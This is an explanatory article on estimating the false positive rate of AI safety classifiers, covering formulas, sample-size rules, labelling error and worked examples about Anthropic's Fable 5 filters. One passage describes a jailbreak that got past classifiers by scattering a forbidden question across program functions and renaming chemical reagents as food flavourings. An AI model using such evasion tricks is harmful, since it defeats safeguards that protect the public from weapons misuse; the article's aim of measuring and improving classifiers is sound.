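# Estimating the false positive rate of AI safety classifiers without access to real user traffic

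## What a false positive rate is and why the traffic is often out of reach

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks requests to an AI model, or the model's replies, and triggers a block when something looks dangerous. It is usually a smaller model than the one it guards. A block replaces the normal answer with either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. For example, when a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

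A false positive is a benign request that the classifier flags, where "benign" means that the model should answer it under the developer's written policy. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of benign requests that the classifier flags. It depends on both the classifier and what people ask. For example, a chemistry teacher is more likely than a novelist to trigger a filter for chemical weapons. Knowing the rate therefore requires knowing something about the traffic, which many of the people who want the rate cannot see.

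By late 2026 the release of new models depended on these filters. Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026; quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The quoted sentence leaves open whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or blocked too much harmless work. A developer can catch more attacks by lowering the score at which a classifier fires, but more harmless requests then set it off. A developer that measured only missed attacks could therefore meet almost any standard by blocking more. Anthropic has openly accepted more false positives in order to catch more attacks. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting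 many false positives. A cybersecurity classifier it added at the end of June flags benign coding and debugging requests more often than before, though the announcement did not say how much more often.

### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can check the request, the reply, or both together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used two classifiers on Anthropic's models. One checked the request. The other scored the reply after each token (a word or part of one) as the model produced it, estimating whether the full reply would be harmful, and cut the reply off once the score passed a threshold.

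*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got through by making both the request and the reply look harmless. They scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, so that the request looked like ordinary code, and told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the reply looked like it was about cooking. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the request that produced it.

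Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing, so developers often screen traffic with a smaller one first. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran silently on live traffic in December 2025, the first stage was a linear probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's own internal activations. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) pairs a probe with a prompted language model in much the same way. With this design, it matters which stage a quoted rate refers to. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged. A cleared exchange doesn't affect the user, so only the final verdict counts towards the false positive rate that users experience.

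Other developers' blocks look different to the user. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds and may hold back a streamed reply while it runs more checks. If a check fails, the user sees no text.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 600 requests, and 500 of those are benign. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

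| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 998,500 | 999,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. The flag rate, the share of all requests that the classifier flags, is 600 out of 1,000,000, or 0.06%. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 100 out of 600, or 16.7%. The FPR is 500 wrongly flagged requests out of 999,000 harmless ones, or 0.05%. The classifier is a poor filter because it missed 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, but those misses don't affect the FPR.

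The FPR is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) illustrates the false discovery rate with fraud detection, where it is the error rate among claims classified as fraudulent. In the table, it is 500 out of 600, or 83.3%. The same 500 mistakes make up five in six blocked requests but only one in 2,000 harmless requests, which is the FPR.

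Precision and the FPR also respond differently to a change in the traffic. If the number of harmful requests falls from 1,000 to 100 in a million and the same classifier still catches one in ten of them, it makes about 10 correct flags and still about 500 wrong ones. Precision drops from 16.7% to 2%, while the FPR stays the same.

One identity ties the four quantities together. Among N requests, the classifier flags N × flag rate. A share of those equal to 1 − precision is benign, so the number of false positives is N × flag rate × (1 − precision). The number of benign requests is N × (1 − base rate). Dividing one by the other, N cancels:

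FPR = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate)

With the numbers from the table, this is 0.0006 × 0.8333 / 0.999, or 0.0005005, the same 0.05% as before. The identity is useful because it splits a quantity nobody can count directly into parts that different people can sometimes obtain separately. Counting false positives over all benign requests would mean labelling a million requests, while measuring precision requires labels only for the 600 flagged requests.

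### A ceiling that needs no labels

Precision cannot be less than zero, so 1 − precision cannot be more than one. Replace it with one and the identity becomes an upper limit:

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − base rate)

In the example, we can calculate the limit without reading any requests. It is 0.0006 / 0.999, or 0.06006%, compared with a true value of 0.05005%.

The formula still includes the base rate, which takes labels to measure, but a high guess is enough. If as many as 1% of requests were harmful, the upper limit on the FPR would be 0.0606%, and at 10% it would be 0.0667%. The flag rate also works as an upper limit on its own, without the base rate. It is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags and the share of benign requests that it flags, which is the FPR. If the classifier flags harmful requests at least as readily as benign ones, as any useful classifier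 does, the FPR cannot exceed that average.

The ceiling from the flag rate overstates the FPR by a factor of 1 / (1 − precision). This factor is 1.2 in the example but would be 10 for a classifier whose flags were right nine times in ten. The ceiling is therefore most useful for classifiers whose flags are mostly wrong, which is common where harmful requests are rare.

When flags outnumber harmful requests, the FPR also has a lower bound. Even if the classifier caught every harmful request, the remaining flags would be false positives, so the FPR is at least (flag rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate). In the example, the base rate is higher than the flag rate, so the formula gives a negative number and doesn't narrow the range.

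Both limits help in reading published figures. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05% for the later system and described the improvement as one in false positive rates. Both figures count correct refusals along with mistaken ones, so neither is an FPR. Still, the later system's FPR can hardly be above 0.05%, and the earlier system's must have been above that unless about a third of one percent of the traffic was harmful, which would be a lot for a classifier aimed at chemical weapons. The improvement is probably real, though the measurements come from different models and different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that an intermediate design refused 0.036% of production traffic and the final design 0.050%. That gap is too small to show which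 design had the lower FPR, because the extra refusals may have been correct.

### Who can see what

Real traffic matters because a classifier's FPR depends on which harmless prompts it is measured on. Suppose a classifier flags 3% of benign biology requests and 0.02% of all other benign requests. On a general chatbot where biology makes up 1% of benign use, its FPR is about 0.05%. At a pharmaceutical company where biology makes up half of benign use, the same classifier at the same setting has an FPR of about 1.5%, thirty times as high. The difference was smaller in one real case. Cunningham and colleagues tuned two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and on production traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

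How much of the production traffic a person can see depends on who they are and on what the customers have signed.

| Who is estimating | Flag rate | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before launch | No | No | No |
| Developer with retained traffic | Yes, by counting | Yes, by labelling flagged requests | Roughly, by labelling a random sample |
| Developer serving zero-retention customers | Yes, if it keeps the verdicts | Only from flagged sessions it may keep | No |
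| Outside auditor with ordinary paid access | No | No | No |

Before launch there is no production traffic. The developer can run the classifier on any number of prompts and inspect every score, but the prompts have to come from another source. A company that adds a classifier to an existing service may have old traffic it can use, although a more capable model may attract different requests.

A developer that retains its traffic is well placed to estimate the FPR. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API (the interface through which businesses build on a model) for up to 30 days, and these may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic already kept the inputs and outputs of its consumer plans, and in June 2026 it extended a 30-day retention rule to business users of its most capable models, as its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains.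 With records like these, a developer can calculate the flag rate by counting flagged requests, and reviewers can estimate precision from a sample of them. The base rate is harder to estimate. If it is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains one harmful request on average, and some samples contain none. But an error in the base rate has little effect on the FPR estimate, since mistaking a base rate of 0.1% for one of 1% changes the estimate by less than a hundredth of its value.

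Zero data retention agreements remove most of this, because the provider keeps no customer prompts or replies after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that its staff cannot review the content. But Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with such an agreement, and a provider that bills for usage also has a count of requests. Dividing flags by requests gives the flag rate, so a developer with no right to read customer prompts can still calculate an upper bound on the FPR. Precision mostly can't be estimated, though perhaps some evidence remains, since Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years when it flags a session for a policy violation. There may not be enough of these sessions to give a fair sample of all flags.

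A company often retains traffic from some customers and not others. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements, for example, do not extend to its consumer plans. If harmful requests are rarer among business customers than among consumers, precision will be lower for the businesses, and applying the precision measured on consumers to them will underestimate their FPR.

The boundary between the two kinds of traffic changes with commercial policy. In August 2026, OpenAI was offering zero retention on its most advanced models, while Anthropic required 30 days' retention, arguing that it could not otherwise detect attacks spread over many requests (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Axios, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic restored zero retention on Fable 5 for eligible customers until a monitoring system that stores data in the customer's own cloud was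 ready (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic, 2026).

An outside auditor with a paid account sees only the verdicts on their own requests. The identity doesn't help, because all three of its inputs describe other people's traffic. The auditor can instead write prompts designed to be benign, send them, and count how many are blocked. This directly measures the FPR on the auditor's prompts, but how it relates to the rate for real users still has to be shown.

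The method also relies on blocks being visible. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and intends users to be able to see when they are switched to another model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made the safeguards covering frontier AI development visible only after launch, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". An auditor also cannot keep sending borderline requests indefinitely. OpenAI warns organisations whose requests repeatedly reach its high risk thresholds. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends their access to the model.

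## Deciding what counts as a false positive

Before gathering data, anyone estimating an FPR has to decide which written policy defines a benign request, whether the developer's intentional blocks count as errors, whose traffic the rate describes, and whether to count requests, sessions or users. Different choices can change the result tenfold, even with the same classifier and traffic.

Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic has published several figures on how often its safeguards intervene. The model launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers), plus a restriction on help with frontier AI development. Anthropic's apps automatically switch flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the API refuses them by default, and that developers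 who want the switch have to set it up.

None of the headline figures is an FPR:

| Published in 2026 | Figure | What it counts | Why it is not an FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, launch of Fable 5 | Under 5% of sessions | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered | Includes correct blocks, and divides by all sessions |
| June, AI development restriction | About 0.03% of traffic | Anthropic's estimate of the traffic the restriction would affect | Includes the requests that the restriction targets |
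| August, biology update | About 85% fewer switches | The fall in biology-related switches to a weaker model, in Anthropic's testing | Gives a change but no starting level |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions | The fall in cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Gives a change but no starting level, and the policy changed too |

### Which policy defines "benign"

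After redeploying Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories into which its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
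| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many, block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, security training | Allow |

The top and bottom rows are easy to label. Blocking a request to debug a web page is a false positive, and blocking a request for ransomware is not.

High-risk dual use is a harder case, because Anthropic agrees that these activities are part of security professionals' daily work. A bank may have hired a penetration tester to break into its own network, but the classifier has no access to the contract. Blocking the tester is correct under Anthropic's policy, but the bank would consider it a mistake. An FPR measured against the developer's policy doesn't count blocks on legitimate work that the policy forbids, so it can be low even if the classifier often blocks legitimate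 users.

Labellers can't tell from Anthropic's policy whether a blocked low-risk dual-use request is a false positive, and the choice can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose a classifier blocks 100 of 10,000 plainly benign requests and 400 of 1,000 low-risk dual-use requests. If only the plainly benign requests count, the false positive rate is 1%. If both groups count, it is 500 out of 11,000, or 4.5%. Counting both seems the better reading of the policy, because Anthropic does not consider low-risk dual use highly concerning and blocks some of it only to let fewer high-risk requests through.

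The policy can also change between two measurements. With Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic thinks such searches are more often used for attacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives and attributes part of it to this change.

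A policy change can account for most of a reported drop in false positives, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old classifier blocked 600 ordinary coding requests and 900 vulnerability searches that the old policy forbade but the new one allows. Given the same requests, the new classifier blocks 550 and 50. If both classifiers are judged by the new policy, false positives fell from 1,500 to 600, a 60% drop. If each is judged by the policy in force at the time, the number stayed at 600. Users are better off either way, because most of the vulnerability searches now go through, but the classifier hardly improved at telling ordinary coding from an attack. Anthropic has not said how much of its own 60% drop came from the policy change and how much from a better classifier. A developer comparing two versions should label both sets of requests under one policy, and give the date of that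 policy along with the rate.

### Whether deliberate over-blocking is an error

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, and calls this the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes the company more confident that harmful requests won't. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

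Anthropic is not consistent about whether these blocks are false positives. Its posts on the cybersecurity safeguards call them that, but its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this would exclude anything blocked on purpose, which could be a lot. During the launch block on biology, for example, a pupil who asked how cells divide and got the weaker model would not have experienced a false positive. Anthropic evidently doesn't read the definition so literally, since it counted such cases among the false positives it expected.

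Anthropic chose to accept the margin. It argued that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It also considers a switch to Opus 4.8 much better for the user than a refusal.

The intention makes no difference to the person who sent a harmless request and did not get the answer they were paying for. Even people well disposed to Anthropic noticed the problem. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, described the visible filters as frustrating and apparently quite sensitive, but accepted that Anthropic was within its rights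 and consistent in using them.

These two views differ on whether the blocks were worth it, but both hold that many of the blocked requests were harmless. Blocks in the margin therefore belong in the FPR. Leaving them out would also give developers an incentive to declare a wider margin, which would lower their published rate without answering any more requests.

A single total has a weakness too, because it doesn't show how to lower the rate. Reducing unintended errors requires a better classifier, while the developer could eliminate deliberate ones immediately by accepting more risk. So a developer should report both counts. For example, if its classifier blocks 3,000 of 1,000,000 benign requests, and 2,400 of the blocked requests fall in the margin, it would report an FPR of 0.30%, made up of 0.24% deliberate and 0.06% unintended.

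The developer needs to fix a rule in advance for separating deliberate blocks from mistakes, so that it can't excuse an embarrassing block afterwards by calling it deliberate. If the margin comes from a cautious threshold, the developer can take the classifier's saved scores, apply the threshold it would have used without a margin, and count the blocks that disappear as deliberate. This doesn't work when the caution comes from the classifier's training. Anthropic, for example, trains its biology classifier from a written set of rules, which it rewrote for the August update to exempt benign uses. In that case the developer needs a list of the harmless topics it has chosen to block, and labellers can check the blocked requests against that list.

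### Requests, sessions or users

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to early data. Session length matters a great deal, but Anthropic did not define a session in the announcement. It could be one question in a chat app or an afternoon's work by a coding agent.

If a classifier flags each benign request with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one false positive in a session of n benign requests is

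1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the FPR per request, p, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1.0% in a session of 10 requests, 4.9% in a session of 50 and 18% in a session of 200. For a person who sends 1,000 requests in a month, it is 63%. A developer's session-level FPR can therefore rise just because customers start using the model for longer tasks, even if p stays the same.

Real flags cluster within sessions, which lowers the share of sessions affected. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each, and 50 of the 50,000 requests are flagged. If every flag lands in a different session, 5% of sessions are affected. If the flags come in groups of five, with each group in a different session, 1% are affected, and if they all land in one session, 0.1% are. Conversely, if 5% of 50-request sessions contain a flag, the flag rate per request could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. "Under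 5% of sessions" is therefore a useful upper bound on the share of sessions with a mistaken block, but it doesn't narrow down the rate per request much.

False positives are likely to cluster, partly because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. Resending a request adds to the clustering. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a flagged message stays in the conversation history, so sending the same request again triggers the block again. A customer's program that retries three times will turn one false positive into four flags unless someone removes the duplicates.

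In other setups, the number of flags understates how much the user loses. When the API's automatic switch is on, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the weaker model without a new flag. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags the tenth request of a 50-request session and the conversation never switches back. The log would contain one flag (2% of requests), even though the weaker model answered 41 requests (82%). Bricken and colleagues advise developers to check the usage record of each response to see whether the weaker model produced it. Developers could use the same records to publish the share of benign requests that the weaker model answered, alongside the share that the classifier flagged.

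Sessions with several agents also complicate the count, because only the agent that receives the refusal moves to the weaker model. One flag in a session with ten agents could count as one affected session out of one, or one affected agent out of ten.

The term "request" also needs a definition. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that the checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results. A web page that the model opened can therefore trigger a classifier even when the user's question is harmless. A labeller who saw only the typed message would be judging different input from what the classifier received.

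Calculating a session rate also requires a definition of a benign session. The strict definition is that every request in the session must be benign. This excludes a session with 49 harmless requests and one harmful one, and it excludes long sessions more often than short ones because they have more chances to contain something harmful. The request is therefore the safer main unit, with session and user rates reported alongside it to show how many people the errors affect.

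Averages per session can also mislead because they don't show how many sessions are affected. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. If ten sessions in a hundred went from five interventions each to two, the average would fall by 60%, but the same ten sessions would still be affected.

### Whose traffic the rate describes

Suppose a classifier blocks 40% of the benign requests from 1% of users, and 0.1% of the benign requests from everyone else. If all users send the same number of requests, the FPR is

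0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.5%

That number is five times the rate most users experience and one-eightieth of the rate in the small group.

The average also changes when people change their behaviour. If the heavily blocked users send five times as many requests as others, the FPR per request is 2.0%. If they get frustrated and send half as many as others, it falls to 0.3%, and a developer watching only the average would see an improvement. The average would also fall if they moved to another product. For example, Anthropic offers vetted security and life-science professionals Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. When biologists transfer to Mythos, Fable's average falls because many blocked requests go with them, even though the biologists who remain are blocked as often as before.

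Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* makes this objection to the launch figure. It argues that, for a frontier model, which users are affected matters more than how many sessions are affected on average, because a safeguard that rarely triggers overall can still change the product for its most advanced users.

The AI development restriction is the clearest published example. Anthropic estimated in the original system card that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If all of that traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent average amounts, the restriction would affect 30% of what they sent. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect 3%. Neither share is negligible for those organisations. The units are also easy to confuse.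 *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) gave the figure as 0.03% of developers instead of 0.03% of traffic.

The estimate was also made for the original, invisible version of the restriction, which weakened the model's answers and was withdrawn by Anthropic within days. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, with "very few false positives", while visible ones have to withstand people probing them. When Anthropic made the restriction visible, it told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The 0.03% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the new version.

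Anthropic described the result of its biology update twice, each time for a different population. In August, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches across its products. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure also covers research topics such as virology and toxicology, which the updated classifier still blocks. Suppose 80 of every 100 switches at launch came from elementary questions and 20 from research. Cutting the first group by 85% leaves 12 switches, and adding the 20 from research gives 32, a total reduction of 68%. Both statements can be right only if research made up very little of the blocked traffic, or if the update also let a good deal of research through.

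The September version allows a rough guess at the absolute rate. If the launch block on "almost all" biology queries caught nearly every elementary question, an 85% fall leaves about 15% of them, or one in seven, still going to a weaker model. This is probably closer to what a biology teacher wants to know than any average over all traffic, though it assumes "almost all" is literally true.

The choice of denominator can even reverse which classifier has the lower false positive rate. Anthropic charges Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 customers for some refusals that arrive before any output in biology, distillation and frontier AI development. It says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026, but gives neither the rates nor their denominator. Suppose a biology classifier blocks 15% of benign biology requests, which make up 1% of benign traffic, and a cybersecurity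 classifier blocks 1% of benign coding requests, which make up 40%. The biology classifier then blocks less of all benign traffic, 0.15% against 0.40%, although its rate within its own subject is fifteen times higher. A developer should therefore publish the rate for each subject and each large group of users, along with each one's share of traffic.

The closest thing to an FPR in Anthropic's publications is a test in the Fable 5.1 system card. The company sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then measured what share of those sessions each newer model's classifiers would block. Apart from any labelling mistakes by the language model, this has the right form for an FPR, since it divides blocked benign sessions by all benign sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of the sessions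 than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. The result covers only defensive security work by people using older models. It doesn't measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks harmless requests overall, or how it treats the pupil with a biology question.

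## Deciding how many prompts to test and how to label them

A classifier that wrongly flags one benign request in 2,000 has a 78% chance of getting through a test of 500 benign prompts without a single flag. With a test that small, testers can barely distinguish it from a classifier that never makes a mistake. The number of prompts they need depends on the claim. Showing that an FPR is below 0.05% takes thousands of benign prompts, and measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands.

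### Showing that the rate is below a limit

If the true FPR is p, the chance that n independent benign prompts produce no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester therefore needs about 6,000 benign prompts with no flags (3 / 0.0005) to show that the FPR is below 0.05%.

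*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives the exact minimum number of prompts needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the false positive rate is below a chosen limit when none are flagged. The formula is log(0.05) / log(1 − limit), rounded up, which gives 299 prompts for a limit of 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. Even if none of the prompts are flagged, the tester can't claim a rate lower than the limit. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically return no failures, which doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. By the rule of three, such a result rules out failure rates above 0.15%, but the true rate could still be 0.1% or 0.001%.

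A good classifier can also easily fail a test that requires zero flags. One with a true FPR of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, gets through 5,990 prompts without a flag only 55% of the time. If it fails and the tester keeps adding prompts until the result improves, the 95% confidence no longer holds. Planning a larger test from the start is better. With about 15,500 prompts, the tester can allow up to three flags and claim a rate below 0.05%, and the same classifier passes 93% of the time.

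Testing several versions of a classifier on the same prompts also raises the number of prompts needed, because one version may pass by luck. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. The paper applies the correction to missed attacks, but the arithmetic is the same for false positives. With 20 candidates, the zero-flag test for a 0.05% false positive rate requires about 12,000 prompts instead of about 6,000.

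All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, warns that related sessions may yield many records but fewer independent observations. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of prompts, m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. If 6,000 prompts come from 600 conversations of ten prompts each and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 3,160, and the upper limit rises from 0.05% to 0.095%. Writing ten paraphrases of each test prompt causes the same problem, probably with a higher correlation.

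### Measuring the rate itself

The precision of a measured FPR depends almost entirely on the number of false positives in the test. A count of k rare events has a standard deviation of about √k, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√k of the estimate. A margin of 20% requires about 96 false positives. If the true FPR is 0.05%, finding that many takes about 192,000 benign prompts.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) rounds 1.96 up to 2 and gives the planning rule n ≈ 4 / (r²p), where r is the margin as a fraction of the rate p. The rule gives 200,000 prompts for the same case. Halving the rate doubles the number of prompts, and halving the margin quadruples it. Measuring a rate of 0.01% to within a tenth of its value takes 4 million prompts.

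When the count is small, the usual "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" is unreliable. With no flags, it even gives an interval of zero width. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this. Its upper end is the rate at which a result as low as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a result as high would occur 2.5% of the time. The Wilson interval is a close approximation that needs only a calculator. For k flags in n prompts, with z = 1.96, it runs between

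(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

Berlin tested a fraud detector that flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate card transactions, a rate of 0.0093%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 0.0043% to 0.0144% |
| Wilson | 0.0055% to 0.0160% |
| Exact | 0.0050% to 0.0160% |

Even with so many transactions, the true rate could be about half the estimate or 1.7 times as high.

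An exact two-sided interval has a higher upper limit than the rule of three. *MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on protecting the memory of AI agents, gives an interval of 0 to 0.4% for a false positive rate of zero in 1,000 benign items, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, rather than 5%, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 3.7/n. Testers should state which version they used.

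### Labelling only what the classifier flags

Very few of the 192,000 prompts need a human label. Once the flag rate is known, labels are needed only to estimate what share of the flagged prompts are benign. Benign prompts are seldom rare among those flagged, so a small labelled sample is usually enough.

Suppose a service has handled 10 million requests and its classifier flagged 8,000 of them, a flag rate of 0.08%. If 60% of the flags are benign and harmful requests are rare, the FPR is 0.08% × 0.60, or 0.048%. Reviewers can estimate the 60% to within 12 percentage points by labelling 64 randomly chosen flags. With 200 labels, the margin falls to 6.8 percentage points, which puts the FPR between 0.043% and 0.053%.

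The method also works on an unlabelled test set. A tester could run 200,000 ordinary prompts through the classifier and label only the 160 or so that it flags. This takes the same amount of computing but reduces the labelling to a day's work. The flag rate then comes from a sample, so the interval has to account for the sampling error in that rate too.

Labeling only the flagged requests doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier missed or what would happen at a lower threshold. It also can't give an FPR for a single topic, such as biology, unless the developer knows how many benign biology requests there were, and most of those were never flagged. The developer also has to sample the flags at random, as in an audit of live blocks, rather than rely on complaints, because users complain about some blocks far more than others.

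### When the labels are wrong

Two careful people can read the same policy and disagree about a flag. Suppose two raters label the same 400 flags and agree that 200 are benign and 120 are harmful. They disagree on the remaining 80, and each rater calls 40 of those benign. Their raw agreement is 80%, but two raters who each called 60% of flags benign at random would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

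For the FPR, the 80 flags on which raters disagree matter more than the kappa. The benign share is anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how those flags are labelled. That range is twice as wide as the sampling error, and labelling more flags won't shrink it. A more expert rater can settle some of the disagreements, but in other cases the policy itself is unclear, as with requests in Anthropic's low-risk dual-use category. For those, the developer should report both ends of the range. The statistical literature mostly doesn't address this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters agree or that a fixed protocol resolves their differences.

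Developers often use a language model, called a judge model, to label requests as benign or harmful because it is much cheaper than using people. Its overall agreement with human labels can be misleading. In a pilot of 54 items in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small judge model matched the author's safety labels 72% of the time but identified none of the 11 items the author considered risky. Giving every item the most common label would have scored 80%. Because one person wrote and labelled the items, the pilot is weak evidence about judges in general, but it shows why a tester should measure a judge's accuracy separately on benign and harmful items.

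Checking whether a judge is consistent with itself is not enough to evaluate it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that questions about the judge itself require either trusted labels or varied wordings of its instructions. A judge's accuracy on one set of prompts also may not carry over to another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes an audit against 6,642 human-verified labels in which judges became substantially less accurate when the material was ambiguous and differed from their usual material.

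Labelling errors distort a measured FPR most when they fall on the same prompts the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 of 1,000,000 benign prompts, and a judge mislabels 300 of the million as harmful. If the judge's errors are random, on average fewer than one falls on a flagged prompt, and the measured FPR stays at 0.05%. If the same alarming words trigger both the judge's errors and the classifier's, all 300 could fall on flagged prompts. The measured FPR would then be 0.02%, even though the judge is 99.97% accurate on benign prompts in both cases.

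*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) proves a general version of this for fraud detection. Undetected fraud that is labeled "legitimate" makes a detector's FPR look too high, by as much as 190% in the paper's experiments. Correcting the labels by marking high-scoring cases as fraud underestimates the FPR more than any other method that relabels the same number of cases and makes the same number of errors, because its errors fall on the cases the detector gets wrong. Tittelfitz got better results from a vote among many weak models, each trained on a separate slice of the data.

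The closest equivalent for a safety classifier is probably a judge from a different developer, built on different training data. People should still check the judge on flagged prompts in particular, because it can do well on ordinary requests and still make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a labeller's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction removes their effect on the average. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation.

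Suppose a labeller recognises 90% of benign flags and 80% of harmful ones, and calls 62% of all flags benign. The 62% is a mixture of benign flags the labeller got right and harmful flags it got wrong. If the true benign share is x, then

0.62 = 0.90x + 0.20(1 − x)

Solving for x gives

x = (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60

The true share of benign flags is 60%, so 600 of 1,000 flags would be benign. The labeller would correctly label 540 of them as benign. It would also mislabel 80 of the 400 harmful flags as benign, bringing the total labelled benign to 620.

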